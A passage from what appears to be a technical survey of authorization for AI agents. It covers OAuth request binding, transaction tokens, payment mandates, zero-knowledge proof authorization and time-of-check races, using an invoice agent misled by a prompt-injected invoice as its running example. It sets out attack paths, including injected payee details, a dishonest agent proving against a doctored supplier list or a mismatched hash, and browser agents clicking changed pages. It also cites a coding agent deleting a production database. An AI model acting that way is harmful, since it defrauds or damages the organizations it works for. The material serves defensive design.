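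In *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures*, Richer, Parecki and colleagues (2026) apply the standard to OAuth. When a client requests a token, its signature must cover the request body. When the client uses the token, the signature must cover the method, the full address and the token itself. It must also be only seconds old and contain a nonce that the client hasn't used before. But the draft only recommends covering the body when the token is used, so a payment service that wants the payee and amount signed must require it. Richer, Parecki and colleagues warn that a signature that covers too little could be attached to a different message.

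The IETF's OAuth working group devoted its September 14, 2026 meeting to this proposal, according to Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*. She cautions that discussing a proposal there does not make it a standard, and the July version was still an individual submission.

In *HTTP Signed Messages*, Richer (2016) proposed copying the token and parts of the request into a JSON object and signing that object. Richer (2021) wrote the first draft based on HTTP Message Signatures. When the working group's chairs asked in October 2021 whether to adopt it, Richer argued that without a common method, applications would keep building isolated ones. The draft expired that December.

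### Inside one organization

A payment service may pass each request through a gateway, a fraud check and a ledger. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a way to stop a compromised program in that sequence from changing the request. The gateway exchanges the caller's access token for a short-lived signed token that contains the request's details, which in the paper's example are an order to buy 100 shares of Microsoft.

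Every program passes the token on unaltered, and none can change the number of shares without invalidating the signature. In the invoice case, the ledger could compare the account it is about to credit with the one in the token.

A transaction token is valid only inside one trust domain, so the company couldn't use its own tokens at an outside payment service. The draft also leaves out the policy for issuing tokens and how each program decides whether a token permits an action. If the gateway received a request to pay the attacker, the token would carry the attacker's account number unchanged to the ledger.

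The draft is further along than the others. By late August 2026, the working group had reached consensus on version 11 but still had to write the accompanying report. It planned to submit the draft to the IETF's steering group in December. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), a separate proposal, would add fields that identify the agent and the person or system that started its work.

### Letting the payment service describe the payment

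Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, come closer to request binding across organizations. In their draft, the protected resource can ask for approval of one particular operation. For the invoice agent, it would go like this:

1. The agent requests the payment with its ordinary access token.
2. The payment service determines that this payment needs its own approval. It returns a challenge, a signed description of the payment with a transaction ID.
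3. The agent passes the challenge on to the client application, which sends it to the authorization server.
4. The authorization server checks the signature and gets approval from the right person, or from a program that applies company policy.
5. The authorization server issues a token for that payment only. It may narrow the details in the challenge but not broaden them.
6. The agent repeats the request with the new token. The payment service compares the approved details and transaction ID with the payment it is about to make.

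In the draft's examples, the challenge is valid for five minutes and the token for two. Rosomakho and colleagues recommend accepting each token only once for high-impact operations.

The agent may not reword the challenge, and the authorization server may not rely on the agent's own description. A misled agent might tell the finance manager that it is paying the usual supplier, but under the draft she would see the payment as the payment service received it.

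But she can only judge the details she is shown. The example challenge gives the amount, £5,000, and the payee's name, "Example Ltd", but not the payee's account number. A real challenge like that would have the same weakness as a policy that identifies suppliers only by name. The draft leaves later documents to define how a challenge can include parts of the original web request.

### Payments as the developed case

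Banks in the European Union already have to tie each approval to a specific payment. Under Delegated Regulation 2018/389, unless an exemption applies, the bank must show a customer the amount and the payee when she approves an online payment. Her approval must produce a code that is valid only for that amount and payee. The sample payment token from Lodderstedt and colleagues carries the label "psd2_sca", a reference to the EU's payment rules.

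A code of this kind issued for a €4,800 payment to the real supplier couldn't be used to pay the attacker. But the rule doesn't require the code to cover the purchase order, so the code wouldn't help the bank notice that the company had already paid the invoice on Monday. The rule also works best when a person looks at each payment.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published by Google, lets a person authorize payments in advance. *Problem Statement* (Yossif, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, explains that the person signs a mandate limiting how much the agent may pay, whom it may pay and which payment instruments it may use, and that AP2 carries this authorization through to the payment.

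Actions other than payments need different limits. A mandate for the PocketOS coding agent, which deleted a production database, would have needed to list the storage volumes the agent could delete. Yossif lists data exports, configuration changes and messages sent in someone's name as other actions that payment mandates don't cover.

### Approving limits now and actions later

Yossif describes the general problem using two moments. At T0, a person sets limits and authorizes an agent to act within them. At T1, the agent takes a particular action, and the person is absent by design. One authorization at T0 may cover thousands of actions at T1.

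The hash procedure can't connect the two moments by itself. If the finance manager signs a mandate in January, she can't include the hash of a payment that the agent will choose in June. With an approval of one exact payment, the payment service tests whether two hashes are equal. With a mandate, someone has to test whether the payment belongs to a set:

q′ ∈ M

Here M is the set of all payments that the manager's mandate permits, such as payments of up to €5,000 to approved suppliers.

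Checking membership requires evaluating the limits each time. The decision point could do this in June and then sign hashes of the chosen payment and the mandate together. The signature would identify the payment and the mandate, but the payment service would have to trust that the decision point had compared them correctly.

Yossif proposes no mechanism but lists six requirements for one:

- It must tie all of an action's parameters to the mandate, since covering only some of them isn't enough.
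- A party other than the agent must be able to check the action without asking the agent, and every such check must give the same answer.
- If the check fails or nobody can complete it, the action must not go ahead.
- The result must include evidence that an outsider can verify without trusting the system that carried out the action.
- The mechanism must work with any transport, agent framework and data format.
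- It should be able to send borderline actions back to the person without asking her about every one.

The last requirement distinguishes hard limits from escalating ones. A hard limit forbids an action outright, such as a payment to anyone who isn't an approved supplier, while an escalating limit returns the choice to the person. The manager might forbid all payments over €5,000 and ask the agent to consult her about any payment over €3,000. Yossif notes that she will hardly ever be consulted if the escalation threshold is too high, so only the hard limits will restrain the agent, and that she will be back to approving every invoice if it is too low.

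Yossif requires every check to give the same verdict whenever the action and the mandate are the same. This is harder to meet than it looks, because the invoice policy also depends on whether the purchase order is still unpaid, and neither the action nor the mandate includes that information.

One solution would be to include those facts in the evidence. The purchasing system could sign a statement that order PO-1187 was unpaid at 10:02, and anyone could then repeat the check with the same inputs. But the company would have to share more of its purchasing data, and everyone would have to trust the purchasing system's statement.

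"Approved suppliers" raises a similar choice. If the mandate contains a fixed list, the manager has to sign a new mandate for every new supplier. If it refers to whatever list is current, someone who can edit the list can change what she has authorized without altering her signature.

An attacker could also target the mandate itself by forging it, substituting another one, widening its limits after she signs, or reusing an old one that she no longer wants to apply. Her signature protects against forgery and widened limits if the payment service has her genuine public key. It doesn't stop someone from presenting an old mandate, so the system also needs a way to tell which one is current.

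### What the signature doesn't establish

Request binding protects a payment from approval until it reaches the payment service. If the agent gets approval to pay the real supplier and then reads the attacker's invoice, it can't use that approval to pay the attacker's account. The payment would also fail if a sub-agent changed the payee on the way to the payment service.

But the planted instruction can also take effect before the agent requests approval. The agent then proposes a payment to the attacker from the start, and every hash matches because every message contains the attacker's account.

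With DPoP or the draft on HTTP Message Signatures, the agent's own software makes the signature, so the payment service would receive a fresh, valid signature over the attacker's payment. The DPoP standard describes a similar weakness for hostile code running inside a client. Even if the private key is in hardware that never releases it, the code can keep getting valid proofs while the client is online. Prompt injection doesn't require hostile code, because the agent's normal software signs whatever request the model generates.

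A signature from the decision point is better evidence because the agent can't produce one, but it shows only that someone with the key approved this exact text. A faulty decision point that didn't check the supplier list would still sign the attacker's payment, and so might a manager who taps "Approve" without reading it.

Adding the policy version doesn't solve this, because the version is only the signer's claim about which rules it applied. The payment service could repeat the whole check if the company gave it the supplier list and the purchase orders. If the company wanted to keep those private, it would need another way to prove the check took place, such as a zero-knowledge proof.

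## Proving that a request met the policy

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *On the Malleability of Groth16 Proofs*, an article from the blockchain project Sui, gives the example of someone proving that she knows a puzzle's solution without showing it. The invoice agent could use the same method to prove that a payment met company policy while keeping the supplier list and purchase orders private.

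In a September 2026 paper in *Frontiers in Computer Science*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández use this idea to build an authorization scheme called cryptographically verifiable agent authorization (CVA). A gateway in front of the protected resource permits a request only if it comes with a valid proof.

### What the agent shows and what it hides

The agent sends the gateway a public statement:

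x = (id, h_q, h_c, pid, n, t)

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| id | The agent's public identifier, computed from its secret key |
| h_q | A hash of the request in canonical form |
| h_c | A hash of the context |
| pid | A hash of the policy's code and version |
| n | A nonce |
| t | The time |

The agent keeps the data that make the statement true. Cryptographers call these data the witness:

w = (sk, ρ, attrs, q, c)

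Here sk is the agent's secret key, and ρ is a random number used with sk to compute the identifier. The policy may depend on private attributes, attrs. The last two items, q and c, are the full request and context from which the two hashes are computed.

The proof shows that the agent knows a witness that satisfies four conditions. In the table, P is the policy, which returns 1 if it allows the request.

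| Condition | Formula | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Commit(sk, ρ) = id | The travel-booking agent uses the invoice agent's proof |
| Request | H(q) = h_q | A proof made for a payment to the supplier authorizes a payment to the attacker |
| Context | H(c) = h_c | A proof that relied on an unpaid purchase order still works after the company has paid |
| Policy | P(attrs, q, c) = 1 | The agent gets a valid proof for a payment that the policy forbids |

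The gateway checks the nonce and the time separately from the four conditions, because it has to keep a record of the nonces it has already accepted. It permits a request if the proof is valid, the nonce is new and the time falls within a window the gateway sets.

### Proving one payment

Suppose the company's policy uses the supplier list as a private attribute and the state of the purchase order as context. A payment of €4,800 to the real supplier would go like this:

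1. The company writes the policy and the other conditions as a circuit, a list of small arithmetic constraints. A one-time setup produces a proving key for the agent and a verification key for the gateway.
2. The agent's software writes the payment in canonical form and computes h_q. It does the same with the context, which includes the fact that order PO-1187 is unpaid, and gets h_c.
3. The software adds a nonce and the time.
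4. It runs the circuit on its own machine, using the secret key, the supplier list, the payment and the context, and produces a proof.
5. It sends the proof and the public statement to the gateway.
6. The gateway checks the proof with the verification key, then checks the nonce and the time. If everything passes, it records the nonce and permits the payment.

The gateway never receives the supplier list or the purchase order. If the agent tries the same steps with the attacker's account, the policy returns 0 because the account isn't on the list, and the agent can't produce a proof that the gateway would accept.

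### Earlier uses of these proofs for agents

Other systems already use zero-knowledge proofs for agents. DIAP, a protocol for decentralized agent identity, uses them to prove who an agent is and who owns it. Binding Agent ID uses them to tie an agent to its user and its code. The Aegis Protocol is closer to CVA because it uses them to prove compliance with a policy. Its security architecture also includes decentralized identifiers and post-quantum cryptography.

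| System | Proves identity | Proves policy compliance | Authorizes before execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAP | Yes | No | No |
| Binding Agent ID | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Aegis | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| CVA | Only ties the proof to an agent | Yes | Yes |

These ratings come from Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández. They see their contribution as treating authorization as a separate thing to prove, tied to one request in one context. The ratings for CVA describe the model as designed, and the prototype does less.

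Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández present their central claim as a falsifiable hypothesis that authorization decisions can take the form of proofs that a request met the policy. There is little doubt that they can in principle. According to Sui, Groth16, the proof system behind the CVA prototype, can handle any statement in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. Checking a request against an ordinary payment policy is easily within that class. It is harder to say which policies fit into a circuit small enough to be practical, and the paper leaves that question open.

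### The prototype

Llambí-Morillas presented a prototype at RootedCON, a security conference in Madrid, in March 2026. The formal model came later. The prototype's public statement has four parts:

x = (id, h_plan, n, t)

Here h_plan is a SHA-256 hash of the agent's plan, which can be one action or a series. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández list three constraints for the prototype: the agent knows the secret behind its identifier, the plan matches h_plan, and the plan and the private attributes satisfy the policy.

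The circuit has 531 constraints. In 20 runs on a desktop computer, preparing the witness took an average of 62 milliseconds, generating the proof took 352 and checking it took 309. Each figure includes the time to start Node.js, which runs the proof software, so a gateway that kept the software running should be faster. The proof is 805 bytes.

At these speeds, an agent that made 100 tool calls would spend about 41 seconds producing proofs. It could save time by making one proof for a whole plan, but that works badly for invoices. The agent would have to read all the invoices before writing the plan, which might then include the attacker's payment. Because h_plan covers the entire plan, a payment service that received a single payment also couldn't recompute the hash without the rest of the plan.

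Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also describe seven kinds of test, such as using the wrong secret, changing the request hash or repeating a nonce. They report only the timings, not the results of these tests. Nobody has independently audited the circuit.

The prototype lacks several parts of the model. It has no context hash, so the public statement does not cover whether the purchase order is unpaid. Adding one is difficult partly because a circuit has a fixed size, while the context can vary in length. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest padding the context to a fixed length or using a hash that processes data block by block, but have built neither.

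The prototype also has no policy identifier, because the policy is part of the circuit. Whenever the company changes its payment limit, it needs a new circuit and new keys, and the gateway has to stop accepting proofs made under the old keys.

Groth16's setup is a further risk because it uses secret random numbers that everyone involved must afterwards delete. Someone who still has those numbers can make a valid-looking proof of any statement, even a false one, using a procedure given in *Another Look at Extraction and Randomization of Groth's zk-SNARK* (Baghery, Kohlweiss and colleagues, 2021). Cryptographers need this procedure to show that proofs reveal nothing, but a dishonest participant in the setup could use it to forge authorizations.

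The prototype handles one agent and one gateway. If the invoice agent passed a payment to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's proof would show that the payment met the policy but not that the invoice agent had authority to pass on. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández propose adding attenuation as a condition, perhaps with each proof checking the one before it, but they leave the details for later work. The proof also can't show that the payment service carries out the request it approved.

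### Can 531 constraints compute SHA-256?

The size of the circuit raises a doubt about whether the prototype ties the policy check to the plan. Each constraint in this kind of circuit contains one multiplication. An ordinary processor computes SHA-256 on 32 bits at a time, but a circuit has to treat many of those bits separately.

SHA-256 has 64 rounds. In each round, one step picks a bit from one of two words at each of 32 positions. The usual circuit for that step needs one multiplication per position, or 64 × 32 = 2,048 over all rounds. That alone is almost four times the size of the prototype's entire circuit, and a full SHA-256 circuit normally takes tens of thousands of constraints.

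The 531-constraint circuit almost certainly doesn't compute SHA-256. Most likely, ordinary software computes the hash and passes the result to the circuit as a number. In that case, nothing in the proof connects the hash to the plan that the policy check examined.

A dishonest agent could exploit this by running the policy check on a €4,800 payment to the supplier but putting the hash of a €4,800 payment to the attacker in the public statement. The gateway would accept the proof. The payment service would then hash the attacker's payment, find that the hashes matched, and pay.

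Hashing the plan with Poseidon, a hash designed for circuits, would fix the problem and keep the circuit fairly small. The prototype already uses Poseidon to compute the agent's identifier, and adding a second input to that hash, together with an unrelated correction, increased the circuit from 429 constraints to 531. The payment service would have to use Poseidon too.

A draft standard published by Ethereum Improvement Proposals instead requires the keccak256 hash for the agent's action, because the program that enforces the decision on Ethereum can compute that hash natively. It reserves Poseidon for other parts of the proof. According to the draft, some proof systems have efficient built-in support for keccak256.

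Keeping SHA-256 and computing it inside the prototype's circuit would make the circuit many times larger. Proofs take longer to generate as the number of constraints grows, so the 352-millisecond figure doesn't apply to that version.

### Moving a proof to another request

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández argue that an attacker who intercepts a valid proof cannot use it for something else, because Groth16 is sound. Soundness means that nobody can produce an accepted proof of a false statement, except with negligible probability. They reason that a single proof valid for two different agents, requests or nonces would break soundness.

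But that follows only if the second statement is false. If an attacker changes only the nonce in a payment that the gateway has already permitted, the same witness still satisfies all four conditions, because none of them mentions the nonce. The new statement is therefore also true. If the old proof worked for it, the attacker could get the supplier paid twice without breaking soundness.

The same objection applies to the rest of the statement. A payment to another approved supplier may also meet the policy, so soundness alone doesn't rule out moving the proof to that payment. Sui illustrates this with two related Sudoku puzzles. An attacker who sees a proof for one puzzle might turn it into a proof for the other without solving it. Soundness would still hold, because the second puzzle has a solution.

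The missing property is simulation extractability, which means roughly that an attacker who has seen other people's proofs still can't prove a new statement without knowing a witness for it. Baghery and colleagues proved that Groth16 has a weak form of this property. Their result assumes that the attacker builds any new proof by combining values already seen, and that the circuit meets a condition on how it uses its public inputs.

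The verifier's calculation shows where the condition comes from. If the public inputs are φ₁, φ₂ and so on up to φ_l, they enter the calculation only through this sum:

y₀ + φ₁y₁ + φ₂y₂ + … + φ_l y_l

The setup fixes each input's y according to how the circuit uses that input. If no constraint uses the nonce, its y is zero, so the nonce doesn't affect the sum and an old proof works with any new nonce. The same problem can arise when the nonce does have a term, if a change in another input can cancel its effect on the sum. Baghery and colleagues therefore require the polynomials behind the public inputs to be linearly independent of one another and of those for the private values.

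*Linear Relations on QAP Polynomials*, by one of the researchers behind the proof, explains this condition and describes a simple way to meet it. For each public input φ, the developer adds the constraint φ × 0 = 0. This is always true, so it doesn't exclude any request, but it gives each public input its own term that nothing else can cancel.

It is less clear whether developers have to add these constraints by hand. Zokyo's *unused public inputs optimized out*, a tutorial for security auditors, warns that an unused public input can disappear when software optimizes the circuit, so that an existing proof works with any value for that input. It notes that Tornado Cash and Semaphore, two privacy tools, add a constraint to prevent this. But Sui and Fractalyze report that snarkjs, the library the CVA prototype uses, adds the constraints automatically.

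If they are right, an attacker can't move one of the prototype's proofs to a new nonce. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández would then have the right conclusion for the wrong reason, because the protection would come from snarkjs's extra constraints and the stronger theorem. The two authors describe their security arguments as informal sketches and leave full proofs for later.

Even with those constraints, anyone can turn a Groth16 proof into a different-looking proof of the same statement. The CVA gateway rejects the altered proof because it keeps a list of used nonces, and the altered proof still has the old nonce. If the gateway kept a list of used proofs instead, the altered proof wouldn't be on it.

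The sender of a proof may not be the one who made it. *On the weak simulation extractability of Groth16 arguments* explains that someone who presents an altered copy may not know the witness. A thief who intercepted the invoice agent's proof couldn't change the payee but could submit the proof before the agent did, so an investigator shouldn't assume that the agent sent the message.

The nonce stops outsiders from reusing a proof, but it doesn't stop the agent from paying the same invoice twice. The agent has the witness, so it can make a new proof of the same payment with a new nonce. To prevent this, the policy has to check that the purchase order is still unpaid. That fact is part of the context, which the prototype leaves out.

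### Where the private facts come from

Even in the full model, none of the four conditions requires the attributes to come from the company. The agent's identifier depends on its secret key and a random number, but not on its attributes. A dishonest agent could therefore add the attacker's account to its own copy of the supplier list and then correctly prove that the payee was on that list.

The context has a similar weakness. The hash h_c fixes which facts the agent used, but the gateway can't use a hash to check whether those facts are true. It would need to get h_c from a source it trusted, such as the company's purchasing system.

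The company could close both gaps by signing the supplier list and the state of each order, and having the circuit or the gateway check the signatures. The company could instead generate proofs on a machine that the agent can't alter and that loads the facts directly from company records. A planted instruction could still mislead the model, but it wouldn't change the supplier list. The gateway would have to trust that machine, though, much as it would otherwise trust a decision point.

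The hashes might also reveal some of what the company wants to hide. The agent's identifier includes a random number, which stops people from guessing what is behind it. The formulas for h_q and h_c include no such number, so anyone who can guess a request can hash the guess and check whether the hashes match. If the context contained only the order number and the word "paid" or "unpaid", an observer who knew the order number would need at most two guesses. Including a random number in each hash would solve this.

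### When a proof is worth the trouble

A payment service that has all the relevant data can evaluate the policy itself. Kodathala's gateway did this in a small fraction of a millisecond, while making and checking a proof in the CVA prototype takes about 0.7 seconds. These measurements cover different policies on different machines, but the ordinary check is clearly much faster. If the payment service lacks the data but trusts the company's decision point, using a signed approval is also faster than using a proof.

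A proof makes more sense when the party checking it shouldn't have the data. American Express (2026) gives the example of a user's assistant that negotiates with a vendor's agent. The assistant has to show that it may spend a certain amount, but knowing the user's exact budget would help the vendor negotiate. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the price is within the budget without revealing the budget.

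Proof that a request met the policy is also useful on blockchains, where the program that checks the request may run in public. In *Confidential Agent Policy Verdicts*, Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad propose that an agent prove its action is allowed under a policy that never appears on the blockchain. One of their examples is a corporate expense card. *ERC-8366*, a proposal for spending policies on Ethereum, also allows private policy settings. It ties each policy to a single-use nonce and lets the policy's owner revoke it until the payment settles.

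*Authorization Without Disclosure* applies the idea to delegation. With OAuth Token Exchange, some component has to read the token's contents to decide whether to allow a request. If that component belongs to another company, that company may learn more about the user or the agents than it needs to know.

For the invoice agent, the data worth hiding are the supplier list, the purchase orders and perhaps the company's spending limits. The company could keep these in its own systems while an outside payment service checked the proof. Hiding the payment details is of little use when the verifier is also the payment service, because it needs the account number and the amount to send the money.

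Proofs can also reduce how much the payment service has to trust the gateway, but only if the service verifies them itself and keeps its own record of used nonces. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández point out that an attacker who takes over the gateway still can't forge a proof for a different request. However, if the service leaves verification to the gateway, the attacker can make the gateway permit the payment without any proof.

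Prompt injection remains a problem whenever the policy allows what the attacker wants. If the company's policy doesn't check the account number, a misled agent could cite an open order for €4,800 and use its own key and accurate company records to produce a valid proof for the payment to the attacker. If the policy does check the account number, the agent can't produce the proof, but an ordinary check would also stop the payment.

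## Whether the authorized action is the one carried out

Suppose a company's decision point approves a payment of €4,800 to a real supplier. The supplier is on the company's list, the purchase order is open, and the signed approval matches the request. The approval still does not guarantee that the payment service, acting a minute or two later, will send that amount to that supplier, or send it only once.

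Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández write the gap like this:

VerifyAuth(x, π) = 1 ⇏ q_exec = q_auth

A valid proof π of the public statement x doesn't imply that q_auth, the request that the proof covers, is equal to q_exec, the request that the system carries out. The agent's software makes the proof before the payment happens, so the proof can't contain information about what the payment service does later. The same is true of a decision point's signature.

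### Three ways an approved payment can go wrong

The payment service may send a different payment from the one approved. For example, a faulty program between the approval and the bank might change the account number. Checking the request's hash catches the change only if it happens before the check. An approval dialog can also show the wrong action. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) cites research in which attackers manipulated approval dialogs so that the system ran a different action from the one the user saw.

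The facts can also change after approval. Suppose the purchasing department suspends the supplier at 10:01, after a report that someone has tampered with its bank details, and the payment goes out at 10:02. The payment is exactly the one the decision point approved, so q_exec equals q_auth, but the company would no longer approve it.

The company can also pay twice. The payment service sends the money, but its reply gets lost. The agent receives a timeout, concludes that the payment failed and requests a second one, which also matches the approval.

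### Time of check to time of use

Programmers call the supplier problem a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race, in which a condition changes after a system checks it but before the system acts on it.

In the classic cases, a program with high privileges checks whether a user may write to a certain file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to one she isn't allowed to write to, and the program opens that one instead. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two common fixes. The program can get a direct reference to the file early and stop relying on its name, or it can use an operation that checks and opens the file in one step.

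Agents make the race easier to exploit because a language model often runs between the check and the action, and it can take seconds to read the result of the check and choose what to do next.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found only two about time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) races. But it argues that the underlying mistake is much more common: authorization is "checked once and trusted forever". For example, a permission granted for one subtask may still work after the subtask ends, and a program may check a tool's description when it first connects and trust the tool from then on.

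Rashidi also describes a related flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code prompts users to say whether they trust a project before it runs the project's code, but in versions before 1.0.111, an untrusted project's code could run before the user answered.

### Measuring the gap between two tool calls

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of TOCTOU races in language-model agents. Lilienthal and Hong started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, which come with correct sequences of tool calls. They removed the prompt injection tasks. They also removed any task that needed fewer than two calls, because a race needs both a check and a later action. The remaining 66 tasks make up TOCTOU-Bench.

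They then went through the correct sequences by hand. They labeled a task vulnerable if an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumed it hadn't changed. They found 56 such tasks.

They tried three defenses:

- **Prompt rewriting.** A model rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
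- **Monitoring.** GPT-4o reads the tool descriptions and marks pairs of calls that could form a race. A monitor stops the agent before it completes such a pair. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences that came with the benchmark and 14% of those that the agent planned itself.
- **Tool fusing.** A single tool makes both calls, so the model doesn't run between them. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

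The monitor did badly because it relied only on tool descriptions, while the people labeling the tasks also considered the user's request and the agent's plan. With all three defenses in place, the share of executed trajectories that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. (A trajectory is the series of calls an agent makes in one run.)

The 12% doesn't contradict the 56 vulnerable tasks (85% of the total), because the two figures measure different things. The 56 are tasks whose correct solution contains an exploitable gap, as judged by a person who read it. The 12% describes what the agent did when it ran, probably as counted by the monitor. A monitor that detects 14% of 55 vulnerable plans would flag about eight, which is 12% of 66. If so, the improvement to 8% means that the monitor flagged about five runs instead of eight, which is little evidence about the dozens of vulnerable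 runs it missed.

Both figures count opportunities for an attack, not successful attacks. Tool fusing has the clearest result, but even 0.07 seconds leaves time for another program to change the data. If the invoice agent used a fused tool to check the supplier and pay, a suspension during that interval would come too late to stop the payment.

### Pages that change before the click

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents that operate a web browser. Such an agent captures the page, uses a model to choose an action, and then performs the action on the live page, which may have changed since the capture. On the Forbes home page, for instance, an advertisement can load late and cover part of the area the agent meant to click.

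A change to the page isn't enough to count as a vulnerability. Jiang and colleagues require two conditions:

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Here s_c is the page when the agent checks it, s_u is the page when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to on page s. The page has to change between the check and the action, and the same action has to refer to a different element or value after the change.

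Their benchmark has nine constructed test cases and five real websites, and covers three kinds of change:

| What changes | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription box appears on top of a link | The agent clicks "Subscribe" |
| Data | A ticket goes from $500 to $700, and the user's limit is $600 | The agent buys it for $700 |
| Validity | A one-time password expires | The login fails, and the agent may keep retrying |

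All ten agents failed on at least one kind of change, and most failed on all three. Agents that clicked at screen coordinates failed when the layout changed, because the button moved but the coordinates stayed the same. Agents that selected the button itself often avoided this mistake. If the button was gone, their action usually just failed.

No design prevented failures caused by changing data or expiring steps. Selecting the right button didn't help when data changed, because the "Buy" button is the same whether the price is $500 or $700.

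The attacker in this study controls a web page but plants no instructions in it, so a filter that looks for planted instructions would find nothing. Jiang and colleagues scored only whether a change led the agent to the wrong action, not how much damage an attacker could have done next.

One remedy is software that records changes to the page while the model is choosing an action. Just before the agent acts, the software checks the record and, if anything relevant has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the window for undetected changes from seconds to around a hundred milliseconds. It can't close the window, because a browser gives outside programs no standard way to freeze a page.

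The method also covers only the page, not the server behind it. If someone else buys the last ticket and the page still shows it as available, the record will be empty and the agent will go ahead.

### Checking and paying in one step

The most reliable way to prevent a race is to make the check and the action atomic, so that no other change can come between them. Databases do this routinely. The payment request could include a condition, such as "pay only if the supplier's record is still at version 7". The payment service would lock the record, compare the version, commit the payment and release the lock. If the purchasing department had suspended the supplier at 10:01, the record would be at version 8 and the payment would fail.

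A payment made this way shows that the condition held when the payment service committed the payment. The company has to trust the service to use the lock correctly.

He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, a design for controlling companies' agents, distinguish three levels of protection:

| Level | What happens | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | The target checks the condition and makes the change atomically | The condition may leave out something important |
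| B | The system checks again just before sending the request | The facts can change after the second check |
| C | The system observes the effect after the target accepts the request | The effect may already be harmful |

They assign levels to particular actions rather than to whole products, because a service might offer an atomic check for one operation but not another. Level A also requires every program that can change the resource to use the atomic operation. If an administrator's script can edit the supplier's record without taking the lock, a race condition is still possible.

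The bigger limitation is that a service can atomically check only data that it controls. If the supplier list is in the company's purchasing system and the money is at a bank, no single lock covers both. The company could send the bank a copy of the list, but the copy might be out of date. The company could also block changes to the supplier's record until the bank replies, but then someone has to decide what to do if the bank never replies.

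Separate approvals can also conflict. He and Yu describe a service that runs on three machines and needs two of them. Two agents each get approval to take a different machine offline. Either action would be safe alone, but together they leave only one machine running. Tying each approval to its exact request doesn't prevent this, because both agents do exactly what the system approved. The system that takes machines offline would have to check how many are still running and remove one in a single atomic step.

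Some systems undo mistakes instead of preventing them. Rashidi describes a sandbox that groups an agent's actions into reversible units, and every rollback succeeded in Rashidi's own tests. Rollback works well for files inside a sandbox but is much less useful for a payment, because the attacker may have moved the money before anyone notices.

### EBL-Core: a grant that works once

Checking the supplier atomically doesn't stop the company from paying the same invoice twice, since the supplier may be approved both times. One solution is a permission that works only once.

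Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, specify such a permission as part of EBL-Core, a set of rules that an implementation must follow. The authors work at a security company in Chengdu, China. EBL-Core keeps the record of a decision separate from the permission to act on it. The record, called an Execution Release Contract, includes:

- the exact action, and the user's structured intent that it must fit
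- the versions of two policies, a root policy and an operational policy that can add restrictions but not remove any
- the evidence that each policy requires, and the evidence supplied
- the context and the time of the decision
- the decision itself, with the reason and a derivation that others can check
- the validity period, the issuer and a nonce

The contract doesn't authorize anything by itself. If the decision was to allow the action, an issuer can create an Execution Grant, which permits that one action. A new grant has the status "issued" and can become "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", after which it can't change back.

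When someone uses the grant, the following happens in one atomic step:

⟨issued, s⟩ → ⟨consumed, Δ(s, x)⟩

Here s is the state of the protected resource, x is the action, and Δ(s, x) is the state after the action. The system consumes the grant at the same moment the action takes effect. Just before this, it has to confirm that the action, policy versions, evidence and context still match those in the contract. Wu and colleagues explicitly reject designs in which another change could occur between this check and the action.

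The main example is a request to transfer up to 10,000 units of USDC, a digital currency, to a recipient named Alice. The agent proposes a transfer of 7,500, which is within the limits set by the root policy (10,000) and the operational policy (9,000). The evidence shows that Alice is a permitted recipient, that the account has enough money and that enough people have approved, so the issuer creates a grant. If someone changes the recipient to Bob, the action no longer matches the grant. The grant also stops working if the approval evidence expires before the transfer.

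Wu and colleagues tested a small Python implementation. It gave the expected result in 34 decision tests and 15 tests of contracts and grants. In each of 100 trials, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, they sent a request to use a grant at the same time as a request to revoke it, and no action took effect after a revocation.

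These tests cover the easiest case, in which the grants and the test effect were both in one program's memory, so a single lock could protect them. A company that keeps its grants on its own server and its money at a bank has no single lock that protects both.

EBL-Core's strictness may also cause delays. In the USDC example, the context includes the account balance and a version number for the ledger. Any other transfer from the account would presumably change both and invalidate every unused grant for it. A company that pays hundreds of invoices a day might have to repeat many of its decisions.

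Most importantly for q_exec and q_auth, Wu and colleagues assume that the component that performs the action, which they call the Effector, does so faithfully. They also assume that there is no other route to the money. EBL-Core can therefore prove that the company released permission for the right payment, but Wu and colleagues assume that the bank made that payment.

### KedgeFlow: claim first, then send

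KedgeFlow is designed for permissions and resources that are in separate systems. For the invoice agent, it would work roughly like this:

1. The company's control system approves the payment and signs a grant. The grant specifies the caller, the action, its exact parameters, the gateway that may use it, the policy version, the expiry time and any condition that the payment service must check.
2. The grant also refers to a single-use allowance. If the company replaces an unused grant, the new grant refers to the same allowance, so the replacement doesn't create permission for a second payment.
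3. The agent sends the payment and the grant to the gateway. The agent has no credentials for the payment service.
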